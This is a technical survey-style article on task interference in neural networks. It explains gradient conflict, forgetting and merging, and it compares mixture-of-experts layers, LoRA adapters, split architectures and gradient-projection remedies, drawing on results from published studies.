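# Separate Modules Against Task Interference: Mixture-of-Experts, Adapters and Split Architectures

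## Shared parameters and three ways to separate tasks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. One network can learn many tasks, usually with the same parameters for all of them. Training on one task can then make the network worse at another, or keep it from getting as good at that task as it would have if trained on it alone. Since about 1990, machine-learning researchers have tried to reduce this problem, which they call task interference, by giving tasks partly separate parameters. Three kinds of design now do this: mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, adapters and split architectures.

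### What a training step does

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a network as layers of connected nodes and a weight as the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The loss measures these mistakes as a single number, which is large when the output is bad. A language model's loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next.

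For each parameter, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient, $g$. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way against its own rate:

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \omega - \eta\, g$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the parameters, and the step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. Training repeats this step many times on different examples.

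Now let two tasks, $j$ and $k$, share $\omega$. A step for task $k$ also moves the loss of task $j$. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WeAct*, a paper on agents that switch between adapters as they work, give the size of that side effect:

$$\mathcal{L}_j(\omega - \eta g_k) - \mathcal{L}_j(\omega) = -\eta\, g_j^{\top} g_k + O(\eta^2)$$

The term $g_j^{\top} g_k$ is an inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. The remainder, $O(\eta^2)$, is negligible when the step is small. Suppose a network has two parameters, and task $j$ has the gradient (1, 2) while task $k$ has (1, −1). Gradient descent lowers the first parameter for both tasks but moves the second in opposite directions. The inner product is 1 − 2 = −1, so with a step size of 0.01, a step for $k$ lowers $k$'s own loss by about 0.02 and raises $j$'s by about 0.01. A negative inner product is called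 a gradient conflict. If $j$'s gradient were (2, 1), the inner product would be +1 and the same step would help both tasks, which is called positive transfer. Whether sharing parameters helps or harms a task therefore depends on the tasks and on the point that training has reached.

Methods for dealing with conflict between tasks either change how shared parameters are updated or give the tasks separate parameters. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier work in this way. The methods it lists for shared parameters are replaying old training data, penalising changes to important weights, and altering gradients so that they conflict less. It argues that no single update direction can serve conflicting objectives, which is too strong a claim for two tasks. In the example above, lowering only the first parameter reduces both losses. The claim becomes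 true once training reaches a point where any improvement on one task makes the other worse. From there, only separate parameters or a larger network can help.

Developers train large models in stages. In pre-training, they show a network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a general base model. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a much smaller, more specific dataset, such as worked mathematics problems or radiological images. Tasks can interfere with each other in either stage when they share one set of parameters. A new round of fine-tuning can also damage what an earlier round achieved. Researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting, and *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) gives the classical explanation that updates for new tasks overwrite the weights that support earlier ones.

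### The transformer block

Most current general-purpose models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. The original used 512 numbers per token and had six blocks in the half that reads the input. Each of those blocks has two parts, and each part adds its output to its input, so the changes to the vector accumulate through the stack.

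The first part is attention, which moves information between tokens. For every token the block computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the token's vector by a learned matrix. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the matches into shares that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

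Softmax is the function that makes the shares, and $d_k$ is the length of a key.

The second part is the feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The feed-forward part widens the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original Transformer), sets negative entries to zero and narrows the vector again. At those sizes, its two matrices hold about 2.1 million weights, about twice as many as the attention part of the same block, which has about 1.05 million. It also processes each token independently, so a designer can use different matrices for different tokens without changing the rest of the layer.

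### Three designs

An MoE layer does exactly that. In place of one feed-forward network it has many parallel ones, the experts, and a small learned function, the router, that picks a few of them for each token:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $S(x)$ the set of experts that the router selects, $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ the share that the router gives it. According to Mu and Lin (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*, the experts usually replace the feed-forward part because it accounts for much of the computation, while replacing attention would disrupt the mechanism on which the transformer depends. An expert outside $S(x)$ adds nothing to the output for that token, so the token's pass through the layer does not update that expert. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token. *A Sovereign,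 Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 23 MoE layers, each with 128 routed experts and one shared expert of twice the width. The router picks six experts per token. The model stores 31.75 billion parameters and uses about 3.31 billion of them for any one token. The formula does not refer to tasks, and two tasks whose tokens go to the same expert still share its parameters.

Adapters leave the pretrained network as it is and add small trainable modules to it. The common kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It takes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, freezes it, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

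$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is very small. In the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a matrix can be 12,288 on each side, which makes about 151 million weights. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. In practice, a constant, $\alpha/r$, multiplies $BA$, mostly to reduce retuning when the rank changes. Each task can have its own $B$ and $A$ over the same frozen $W_0$. Shi and colleagues train one adapter for planning, one for searching and one for writing, and the gradient of the planning loss with respect to the other two adapters is exactly zero. The system then needs a way to choose the right adapter for the current task.

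Split architectures separate larger parts of a model, giving each broad kind of task or input its own branch or set of weights. *MOSAIC* (2026) is a transformer that divides its parameters by modality (the kind of input). Each modality keeps its own feature space, and attention between modalities carries information across. The label "split architecture" is loose. Lin and colleagues apply it to *BERT and PALs* (Stickland and Murray, 2019), whose design is close to an adapter. All tasks share the language model BERT, and each has its own small attention layers running in parallel with the shared ones. On GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests, this design matched separately fine-tuned models with about seven times fewer parameters. It assumes that the system always knows which task it faces, which is easy to satisfy on a benchmark but harder in an open conversation.

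### Where the idea came from

The MoE design began as a remedy for interference. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues wrote that training one network on different subtasks causes "strong interference effects that lead to slow learning and poor generalization". They proposed using separate expert networks, with a gating network that sends each training case to one or a few of them. If the answer is wrong, only those experts and the gating network change. The gating network is the ancestor of today's router. Hampshire and Waibel had built a similar system in 1989, but they needed to know the division into subtasks before training, whereas Jacobs and colleagues wanted the system to find it.

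To get there they changed the error function. Earlier versions blended the experts' outputs $o_i$ in proportions $p_i$ and compared the blend with the desired output $d$:

$$E = \Big\| d - \sum_i p_i o_i \Big\|^2$$

Under this error each expert has to correct whatever the others leave over. When one expert changes, the leftover changes, and so does the target of every other expert. The parameters are separate but the learning is not. The 1991 paper instead treats the gating network as choosing one expert at random with probability $p_i$, and averages the error over that choice:

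$$E = \sum_i p_i\, \| d - o_i \|^2$$

Each expert now has to produce the whole answer, and the weights of the others no longer affect what it is aiming for. Some coupling survives through the gating network, which may hand out cases differently when an expert improves. (For the simulations they used a logarithmic variant that adapts the best-fitting expert fastest.)

The first test was small, using four vowels from 75 speakers, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Each vowel was reduced to two resonance frequencies. Mixtures of four and eight experts learned about twice as fast as single networks of comparable size, reaching the target error after an average of 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data, compared with 2,209 and 2,435 for the single networks. All of them were 90% accurate on the test speakers. Each mixture ended up using only two or three of its experts.

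Nowlan and Hinton's *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* then compared mixtures with single networks on ten vowels. On speakers outside the training set, the mixture had an error rate of 15.1% and the single network 23.3%. With extra information about the speaker's category and vocal range, the rates were 6.2% and 16.1%. The comparison was unequal because the mixtures began with more parameters (in one case almost 3,600 against about 1,200) and received the extra information only through the gating network. Still, the single networks did worse on their own training data than the mixtures did on new speakers, so overfitting cannot explain the gap. Neither paper tested interference between abilities as different as planning and writing, since the "subtasks" were groups of vowels or speakers within one classification problem.

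The design later spread for a different reason. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted to add parameters without a matching rise in computation. They placed an MoE layer with up to thousands of experts between layers of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that preceded the transformer. Their largest models had 137 billion parameters. In one series of models, they kept computation roughly constant, with four experts active per input, and varied the total number of experts. The model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) than ordinary networks with the same computation. It also slightly beat the best published result at equal training length, with about 6% of the computation.

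Their layer also went back to adding up the outputs of several experts, which the 1991 paper had rejected because it couples the experts. Selecting only a few experts limits the coupling to those few but does not remove it. Capacity also remains a motive for using MoE. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls MoE the main way in which production systems separate a model's capacity from the compute needed to run it. The popularity of MoE models is therefore weak evidence that they keep tasks apart, because developers have sufficient reason to build them for capacity alone.

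### The argument for separate modules

The case for using any of the three designs to remove interference has four premises: tasks that share parameters interfere, separate parameters remove the interference, the added memory is acceptable, and designers can assign modules to tasks without losing useful sharing.

Researchers broadly agree that, in fine-tuning, progress on some tasks comes at the expense of others. *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal* (Wang, Liang and Peng, 2025) starts from this "seesaw" effect. Tasks do not always conflict, since the inner product of their gradients can be positive, but the argument for separating them requires only that conflicts be frequent and large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of a remedy.

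If each task has its own module, training on task $k$ cannot alter the module of task $j$, so separate parameters prevent interference by construction in this narrow sense. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) presents both MoE and LoRA as remedies for this reason, and *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes assigning relatively independent modules to tasks in similar terms. This protection applies only to updates to the separate parameters. An MoE transformer normally shares its attention layers and router across tasks, so tasks can still interfere there. Separate modules may also work poorly together when they are merged or used in turn on one job.

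The designs differ greatly in how much memory they need. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 LoRA versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes of storage, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 fully fine-tuned copies. Lin and colleagues attribute significant memory overhead and structural complexity to modular designs as a group.

The last premise is the most doubtful. Lin and colleagues argue that modules assigned by hand often fail to scale to hundreds of fine-grained capabilities and may fragment knowledge. They support this with a citation, and their main experimental comparison includes no MoE, adapter or split network. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) makes the related criticism that task-specific modules avoid negative transfer by giving up the benefit of learning related tasks together, and that they scale poorly as tasks multiply. *MOSAIC*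 acknowledges a similar problem in its own design, where each new modality adds a partition and more pairs to connect, while the capacity for each pair shrinks.

Assigning modules by hand gets harder as capabilities are added, because it means deciding for every pair whether the two should learn together. Three hundred capabilities make 44,850 pairs, and for most of those nobody has measured whether sharing would help or hurt.

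## What task interference is and how it is measured

Nobody needs 44,850 training runs to get a first impression of those pairs. A researcher can compute one gradient for each capability and compare the gradients two at a time. The comparison relies on the earlier formula for the side effect of a step, the first-order rule. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its slope and curvature there, also gives the main part of the remainder that the rule ignores. For a small change $\delta$ in the shared parameters,

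$$\mathcal{L}_j(\omega+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_j(\omega) + g_j^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_j\,\delta$$

where $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of task $j$'s loss. A gradient step on task $k$ sets $\delta = -\eta g_k$, which gives

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_j \approx -\eta\, g_j^{\top}g_k + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_k^{\top}H_j\,g_k$$

The first term is the first-order rule. Once training has brought task $j$ to a minimum, $g_j$ is zero, so only the second term, the curvature term, remains.

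The inner product equals $\|g_j\|\,\|g_k\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. Researchers usually report only the cosine, which ignores the gradients' lengths and runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for right angles to 1 for the same direction. Estimating it takes little compute. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) averages gradients over at most 200 examples per dataset. On 100 tasks combining images and text, these estimates had a mean cosine of 0.85 with gradients from 1,000 examples, and keeping only one gradient entry in five hardly changed the similarities between datasets. Comparing 300 capabilities would take 300 such gradients, plus the arithmetic to compare them.

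Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Uni-Perceiver-MoE*, turned the first-order rule into a metric for a model that handles both images and text. Let $D_{j\to i}$ be the drop in task $i$'s loss after a step of fixed length $\lambda$ along task $j$'s gradient, averaged over batches of task $j$. By the first-order rule,

$$D_{j\to i} \approx \lambda\, g_i^{\top} u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the average of task $j$'s gradients after each has been scaled to length 1. The interference of $j$ on $i$ is the ratio $D_{j\to i}/D_{i\to i}$, averaged over batches of task $i$.

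The denominator is the drop that task $i$ gets from a step of its own. A value of 1 means that training on $j$ helps $i$ as much as training on $i$ does, and a negative value means harm. They sampled 100 batches per task from a trained model and computed the metric at the feed-forward parts of two blocks, one early and one late:

| Task trained | Task affected | Block 4 | Block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
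| Image classification | Filling in masked words | 0.07 | −1.65 |
| Image classification | Image captioning | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Filling in masked words | Image classification | −0.57 | −2.91 |
| Filling in masked words | Image captioning | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Image captioning | Image classification | 1.29 | −2.45 |
| Image captioning | Filling in masked words | 0.68 | −1.05 |

Captioning helps both other tasks in block 4 and hurts both in block 12, so the same pair of tasks can cooperate in one layer and conflict in another. The sizes of these effects are less reliable, because values such as −2.91 partly reflect noise between batches. If every batch of a task gave the same gradient, the metric would equal the cosine, so it would stay between −1 and 1 and be the same in both directions of a pair.

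Gradient cosines are also less reliable when tasks do not share inputs. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) tested them on SIDER, a dataset in which every chemical compound has a label for every task. Gradient similarity there had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed relations between tasks. The correlation fell steadily as the compounds were divided so that tasks shared fewer of them, because the gradients then also reflected differences between the compounds. Most language tasks have no inputs in common, so their cosines probably reflect differences between inputs as well as relations between tasks.

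### Conflict without a need for separate modules

A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients, even when measured correctly, describes one moment in training and cannot show that the tasks need separate parameters. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, whose value is the output, and the target is +1 for task A and −1 for task B. The losses are $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$. Their sum is lowest at $w = 0$, where each task still has a loss of 1. The gradients there are −2 and +2, and any move that helps one task hurts the other.

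Now add an input $t$ that names the task, +1 for A and −1 for B, and let the output be $w + v\,t$. Start from $w = v = 0$. Task A's gradient is (−2, −2) and task B's is (2, −2). The two tasks conflict on $w$ as before, but they agree on $v$, and the summed gradient is (0, −4). One step of size 0.25 takes $v$ to 1 and leaves $w$ at 0, which gives the right output for both tasks. The conflict on $w$ did no damage because the two gradients on $w$ cancelled.

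Sharing saved no weights here, because giving each of the two tasks its own weight would also take two. But nobody had to reserve a weight for either task. The extra parameters removed the interference because the input identified the task, and a language model's prompt usually identifies the task too.

### Five problems with one name

Researchers use "interference" for gradient conflict, for one task's gradients overwhelming another's, for having too few parameters for all the tasks, for forgetting when tasks are learned one after another, and for the damage from merging separately trained updates. A method that fixes one of these problems can fail to help with the others.

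Some recent studies of language models have found little outright gradient conflict. In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search tool, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The gradients from reasoning tokens and tool-use tokens were nearly at right angles. Shi and colleagues trained one shared adapter on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B to plan, search and write. They compared the gradients for the three tasks at ten points during training, and most of the cosines were positive.

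Li and colleagues nevertheless report that reasoning and tool use compete. They compared the untrained model, one trained on reasoning tokens only, one trained on tool-use tokens only, and one trained on both. If $z$ is the log-odds of a correct answer, their interaction term for a question works out as

$$\lambda = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{reasoning}} - z_{\text{tool}} + z_{\text{untrained}}$$

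$\lambda$ was negative for most questions, but this is weaker evidence of interference than it looks, because a negative value means only that joint training added less than the sum of the two separate gains. Suppose the untrained model is right half the time, each specialist 90% of the time and the joint model 95% of the time. The joint model is the best of the four, yet $\lambda$ is about −1.45. In the experiment, the negative values were concentrated on questions that each specialist already answered well. The capacity control is more persuasive. A single adapter with the same total rank as two separate ones did about as well as the ordinary shared model, and the separate pair did better.

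Gradients at right angles can still leave one task behind. When training mixes tasks in proportions $p_k$, Shi and colleagues show that task $i$'s loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\; g_i^{\top}\sum_k p_k\, g_k$$

If the tasks' gradients are at right angles, the product reduces to task $i$'s own term, $p_i\|g_i\|^2$, so each task's loss falls in proportion to its share of the data times the squared length of its gradient. With equal shares and gradients of length 3 and 1, one loss falls nine times as fast as the other. In the Qwen3-32B run, the ratio between the longest and shortest gradient grew during training, and writing had the shortest gradient after the first checkpoint.

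Forgetting can happen without gradient conflict. In the single-weight example, if training on task A has finished at $w = 1$, A's gradient is zero. Its inner product with B's gradient is therefore also zero, and the first-order rule predicts no harm. But a step of size 0.1 on task B moves $w$ to 0.6 and raises A's loss from 0 to 0.16, entirely because of the curvature term. Shi and colleagues give this explanation for the forgetting they saw when one shared adapter learned the three abilities in turn. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the cosines during joint rather than sequential training.

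Whether a model trains on tasks together or one after another can matter more than which tasks they are. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic and code. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers, mixing the four datasets raised accuracy on every task, by a relative 7.4% on average. Training on them one after another left average accuracy 23.1% below its starting point. Most of that drop came from logic, which fell from 31% to 9%, while code lost less than one percentage point. Reinforcement learning in the same stages improved all four tasks, by 24.9% on average.

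They trace the difference partly to the size of the updates, which had an average length of about 0.03 under reinforcement learning and 7.4 under supervised training. The training signal also differs. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and weights each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. These weights sum to zero, so any component the answers' gradients share cancels out. The cosine between different tasks' updates was around 0.00001 under reinforcement learning, compared with 0.1 or more under supervised training.

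Merging can cause interference even between tasks that were never trained together. Suppose each task has its own update $\Delta W_k$ to a frozen matrix, and a developer adds all the updates to that matrix. For an input $h$ from task $k$, the merged matrix produces the output learned for task $k$ plus an extra term, $\sum_{i\neq k}\Delta W_i h$, which was absent during that task's training. In *BYOM*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) split one dataset of car photographs into two tasks with different labels, fine-tuned an image model on each, and merged the results. The merged model was far less accurate than the two specialists at every mixing proportion, even though the tasks were similar. Merging more tasks reduced accuracy further.

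### Sharing in larger models

Of the forms of task interference, the one caused by a shortage of shared parameters has been measured the longest. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, analysed a linear network with a shared layer of width $r$ and a private output for each of $k$ tasks. Each task needs one direction in the shared layer, so if $r \geq k$, the layer can hold every task's own best solution. The tasks then need not interfere, but they need not help each other either. If $r < k$, the tasks must share directions, which can help or harm them.

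They then tried this on six text-classification tasks with an LSTM. The best shared model had a width of 100, while the best separate models had widths totaling 1,205. Sharing improved four tasks and hurt two. It raised accuracy on one set of movie reviews from 76.4% to 96.0% and lowered accuracy on classifying questions from 85.7% to 78.7%.

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, measured the finished models instead of single steps. For a given language pair they compared the test loss of a model trained on that pair alone with the loss of a multilingual model:

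$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{alone}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{multi}}}{\mathcal{L}^{\text{alone}}}$$

A negative value means interference: the network does worse than it would have done if trained on the task alone. In one setting, English–Spanish made up 15 million of 75 million training sentence pairs. Interference was severe in transformers with 11 and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million, and at about 705 million the other languages clearly helped. Transfer therefore increased with size. This is compatible with the linear analysis, although that analysis might suggest that transfer would vanish, because it proves only that a solution without transfer exists, and training may not reach that solution.

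Shared models can also beat separate ones when the models are small. *Sparsely Activated Mixture-of-Experts are Robust Multi-Task Learners* (Gupta, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) tested a 22-million-parameter language model on eight GLUE tasks. Separate models averaged 80.9, while an ordinary shared model, fine-tuned briefly on each task afterwards, averaged 82.1. Most of the gain came from tasks with little data. The score on the smallest task, which had 2,500 examples, rose from 70.7 to 77.9, while scores on the four largest changed by less than half a point.

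Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) proposed a mechanism for the effect of size in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained small networks on 32 regression tasks, some common and some rare, all simple enough for even the smaller networks to learn. In one test they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then showed it again. Narrow networks learned a little of the task each time, but updates for the common tasks overwrote it before the task reappeared. Wide networks learned the common tasks almost completely, so their gradients on those tasks became weak, and the rare task's features survived and accumulated. This agrees with the expansion at the start of this section, since both of its terms shrink as $g_k$ does.

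Huang and colleagues then tested this by adding new tasks at controlled frequencies to the pre-training data of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and they had less gradient interference between tasks. *ATLAS* (2025) reports a similar trend for languages, where interference between pairs in small models falls towards zero in larger ones.

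In fine-tuning, however, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that interference under GRPO was worse in the 7-billion-parameter version of a mathematics model than in smaller models. After training, the larger model could fall behind the 1.5-billion-parameter version when both had many attempts at each problem. Size seems to help most when a network learns its tasks together from a large mixture, and this benefit does not necessarily carry over to later training on a narrow goal.

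It is also hard to predict which tasks will hurt each other. Shaham and colleagues found that the similarity of languages hardly mattered once each had enough data. *Interference Matrix* (2025), which covers 83 languages in a different kind of transformer, found that interference followed writing script more closely than language family, and that language A could hurt B without B hurting A. In *Donors and Recipients* (2025), fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, brought large gains on other tasks in Gemma 3 4B, but small and occasionally negative effects in the Qwen 2.5 models. Assigning tasks to modules by their apparent similarity could therefore easily go wrong, and a pattern of interference measured in one model may not hold in another.

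### Remedies that keep the parameters shared

Gradient projection deletes the conflicting part of a gradient before the step. When $g_i^{\top}g_j < 0$, it replaces $g_i$ with

$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{g_i^{\top}g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

The new gradient is at right angles to $g_j$, so a small step along it leaves task $j$'s loss unchanged to first order. PCGrad, from 2020, is the best-known version. For the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −1) from the earlier example, the plain sum is (2, 1), and a step of size 0.01 lowers the two losses by 0.04 and 0.01. Projection turns the gradients into (1.5, 1.5) and (1.2, −0.6), whose sum is (2.7, 0.9), and the same step size lowers the losses by 0.045 and 0.018. Part of that gain comes from the new sum being a longer vector. If both sums had the same length, the first task would gain a little less than before and the second about 40% more, so projection mostly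 evens out progress between the tasks. In the one-weight network, projection achieves nothing because it reduces either gradient to zero.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, apply gradient projection separately to the matrices $A$ and $B$ of one shared LoRA adapter, a method they call Ortho-LoRA. They tested it on three GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model. Three separate adapters of rank 8 averaged 89.9, one shared adapter 88.4, and the shared adapter with projection 89.6. Projection therefore recovered 80% of the loss from sharing, although they report 95% in the abstract.

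Raising the shared adapter's rank from 8 to 32 also helped. The average without projection rose to 89.2, and the benefit of projection shrank from 1.2 points to 0.7. Three rank-8 adapters have as many parameters as one rank-24 adapter, so the extra parameters may explain between a third and a half of the advantage of separate adapters in this test.

Projection needs a separate gradient for every task at every step. With three tasks, Ortho-LoRA took 1.4 times as long to train, and training time would rise steeply with hundreds of capabilities. The network's actual step may also differ from the projected one, because common optimisers average over past gradients and rescale each parameter. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) found, in a simplified mathematical model, that the actual step was less likely to be free of conflict when conflicts were strong, the optimiser lagged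 further behind, there were many tasks, or there were few trainable parameters, as there are in adapters by design.

Loss weighting is simpler. Training minimises $\sum_t \alpha_t \mathcal{L}_t$, so a larger weight $\alpha_t$ makes task $t$ count for more. This helps when one task's gradients swamp the others' or one task has unreliable labels. Wu and colleagues computed weights that favoured cleaner tasks. When they replaced 20% of one task's labels with random ones in chest X-ray data, these weights beat equal ones by 1.0 point on average on the usual accuracy measure. Weighting cannot make opposed tasks compatible. In the one-weight network, giving task A the weight $\alpha$ and task B the weight $1-\alpha$ moves the best compromise to $w = 2\alpha - 1$, which only shifts error from one task to the other.

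Changing how often each task appears in the data has a similar effect. Shaham and colleagues sampled language pairs with probability proportional to their share of the data raised to the power $1/T$. A higher temperature $T$ makes small languages appear more often. Earlier work had mostly used $T = 5$, but in their two larger models, values of 1 or 2 were often better for both large and small languages. They suspect that some earlier reports of severe interference came from poorly chosen settings.

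The earlier gains reported for specialised optimisers may also have come from weak baselines. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites two large studies from 2022 in which ordinary training matched these optimisers once researchers had tuned the task weights. Ortho-LoRA's result is open to the same objection, since its shared baseline simply minimised the sum of the three losses.

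## A separate adapter for each task

Under projection, loss weighting and resampling, tasks still compete for the same parameters. Giving each task its own LoRA adapter over a frozen base model prevents this competition during training. Only adapter $k$ is active while task $k$ trains, so the gradient of its loss with respect to every other adapter is zero. The curvature term is also zero, because a step on task $k$ changes no parameters that task $j$ uses. Separate adapters therefore prevent both gradient conflict and forgetting, however different the tasks are.

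The guarantee fails if the base model also trains. Li and colleagues, who gave one adapter to reasoning and another to tool use, point out that both adapters' gradients would then flow into the shared base. It also fails if a router blends several adapters for the same token. Suppose the layer adds $\sum_i \omega_i B_i A_i x$ to its output, where $\omega_i$ is the weight that the router gives adapter $i$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, then

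$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B_i} = \omega_i\,\delta\,(A_i x)^{\top}$$

so each token changes every adapter whose weight is above zero.

Isolation during training is also a poor guide to how the adapters perform afterward. The system can switch to a single adapter, mix several in proportions that depend on the input, or add them all to the base before use (static merging). Switching keeps each adapter unchanged but requires a way to choose the right one. Static merging avoids that choice, but every input then passes through updates learned for other tasks.

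### Training three abilities in turn

Shi and colleagues tested how much a shared adapter forgets. They took recorded research sessions, picked out the planning, searching and writing in each, and trained Qwen3-32B on the three abilities one after another, in all six possible orders. Each order used 384 sessions and 96 updates per ability.

The experiment compared four arrangements. Two used a single shared adapter, of rank 32 in one and rank 96 in the other. The rank-96 adapter has as many parameters as three rank-32 adapters. The other two arrangements used three rank-32 adapters. In one, each ability had its own adapter. In the other, the abilities were randomly assigned to adapters for each session, so every adapter received data from all three abilities.

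The measure was how often the model's top guess for the next token matched the recorded session. The table shows how many percentage points each ability gained by the end of its own stage, and then how many it had lost by the end of the run. Each figure is an average over the four orders in which another ability came after it.

| Arrangement | Planning | Searching | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter, rank 32 | +14.28, −1.67 | +6.95, −1.57 | +3.05, −1.41 |
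| One shared adapter, rank 96 | +14.31, −1.82 | +6.81, −1.68 | +3.06, −1.50 |
| Three adapters, random | +13.36, −1.32 | +6.16, −0.96 | +2.58, −1.09 |
| Three adapters, one per ability | +14.22, 0 | +6.84, 0 | +3.09, 0 |

Extra capacity did not reduce forgetting. The rank-96 adapter lost 1.67 points on average and the rank-32 adapter lost 1.55. Writing had the largest relative loss, almost half of a small gain, and most of that loss came within the first few checkpoints of the next stage.

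Splitting the parameters at random, without regard to ability, brought no net benefit over the shared rank-96 adapter. The randomly separated adapters lost only 1.12 points on average, but they had also learned less. Subtracting losses from gains leaves an average of 6.24 points for random separation, 6.39 for the shared adapter and 8.05 for one adapter per ability.

The zeros in the last row follow from the design, but the gains in that row had to be measured. The separate adapters learned about as much as the shared ones, so separation did not slow learning, and training on one stage did not visibly help with the next. The evidence is thin, because all 24 runs used one random seed and the measure was how well the models predicted recorded text, not whether they succeeded at research.

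Isolating tasks in separate adapters also doesn't prevent interference between two rounds of training on the same adapter. Shi and colleagues later continued training the writing adapter on 795 new examples of scholarly writing, without replaying old data. With prescribed switching, scores on ResearchQA, a test of answers to scholarly questions, rose from 58.33 to 60.72. The adapter's average loss per token fell from 1.27 to 1.02 on the new kind of writing but rose from 0.46 to 0.50 on the original kind, because both kinds shared the same parameters. The planning and searching adapters did not change.

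### Switching during a job

Shi and colleagues' WeAct system switches adapters through the model's ordinary tool calls. One call loads an adapter and another releases it, while the conversation so far stays in place. Each adapter trains on sessions that include the earlier work, but its loss counts only the tokens of its own stage and the call that hands back control. In the "soft" version the model decides when to load an adapter, while in the "hard" version the software prescribes planning, then searching, then writing.

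They tested both versions on eight sets of questions that need several steps and often web searches:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| WeAct, prescribed switching | 45.47% |
| WeAct, model chooses | 43.21% |
| Full fine-tuning of the base model | 42.80% |
| One shared LoRA adapter, rank 128 | 38.73% |
| Best static merge of the three adapters | 35.66% |
| Base model with a reasoning-and-tools prompt | 33.09% |

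Each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the lead of prescribed switching over full fine-tuning is about 1.7 standard errors of the difference, which is suggestive. Its lead over the shared adapter is much clearer, at 6.74 points. The shared adapter has as many parameters as the three separate adapters combined.

It is unclear how much of that lead is due to isolation. The three adapters used about twice the training compute of the shared one. Prescribed switching also imposes an order of work, and loading an adapter returns written instructions for the stage. The order and the instructions could help even a model whose weights never changed. When the model did its own switching, it matched full fine-tuning on one benchmark, beat it on four and fell behind on three.

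Shi and colleagues also measured general abilities with external tools turned off. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 20% and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 19%. With WeAct, MMLU-Pro scores rose slightly and IFEval scores fell by about 4%. But with the single rank-128 adapter, the scores fell by only 1% and 4%. Most of the protection therefore comes from freezing the base, and dividing the adapter into three adds little.

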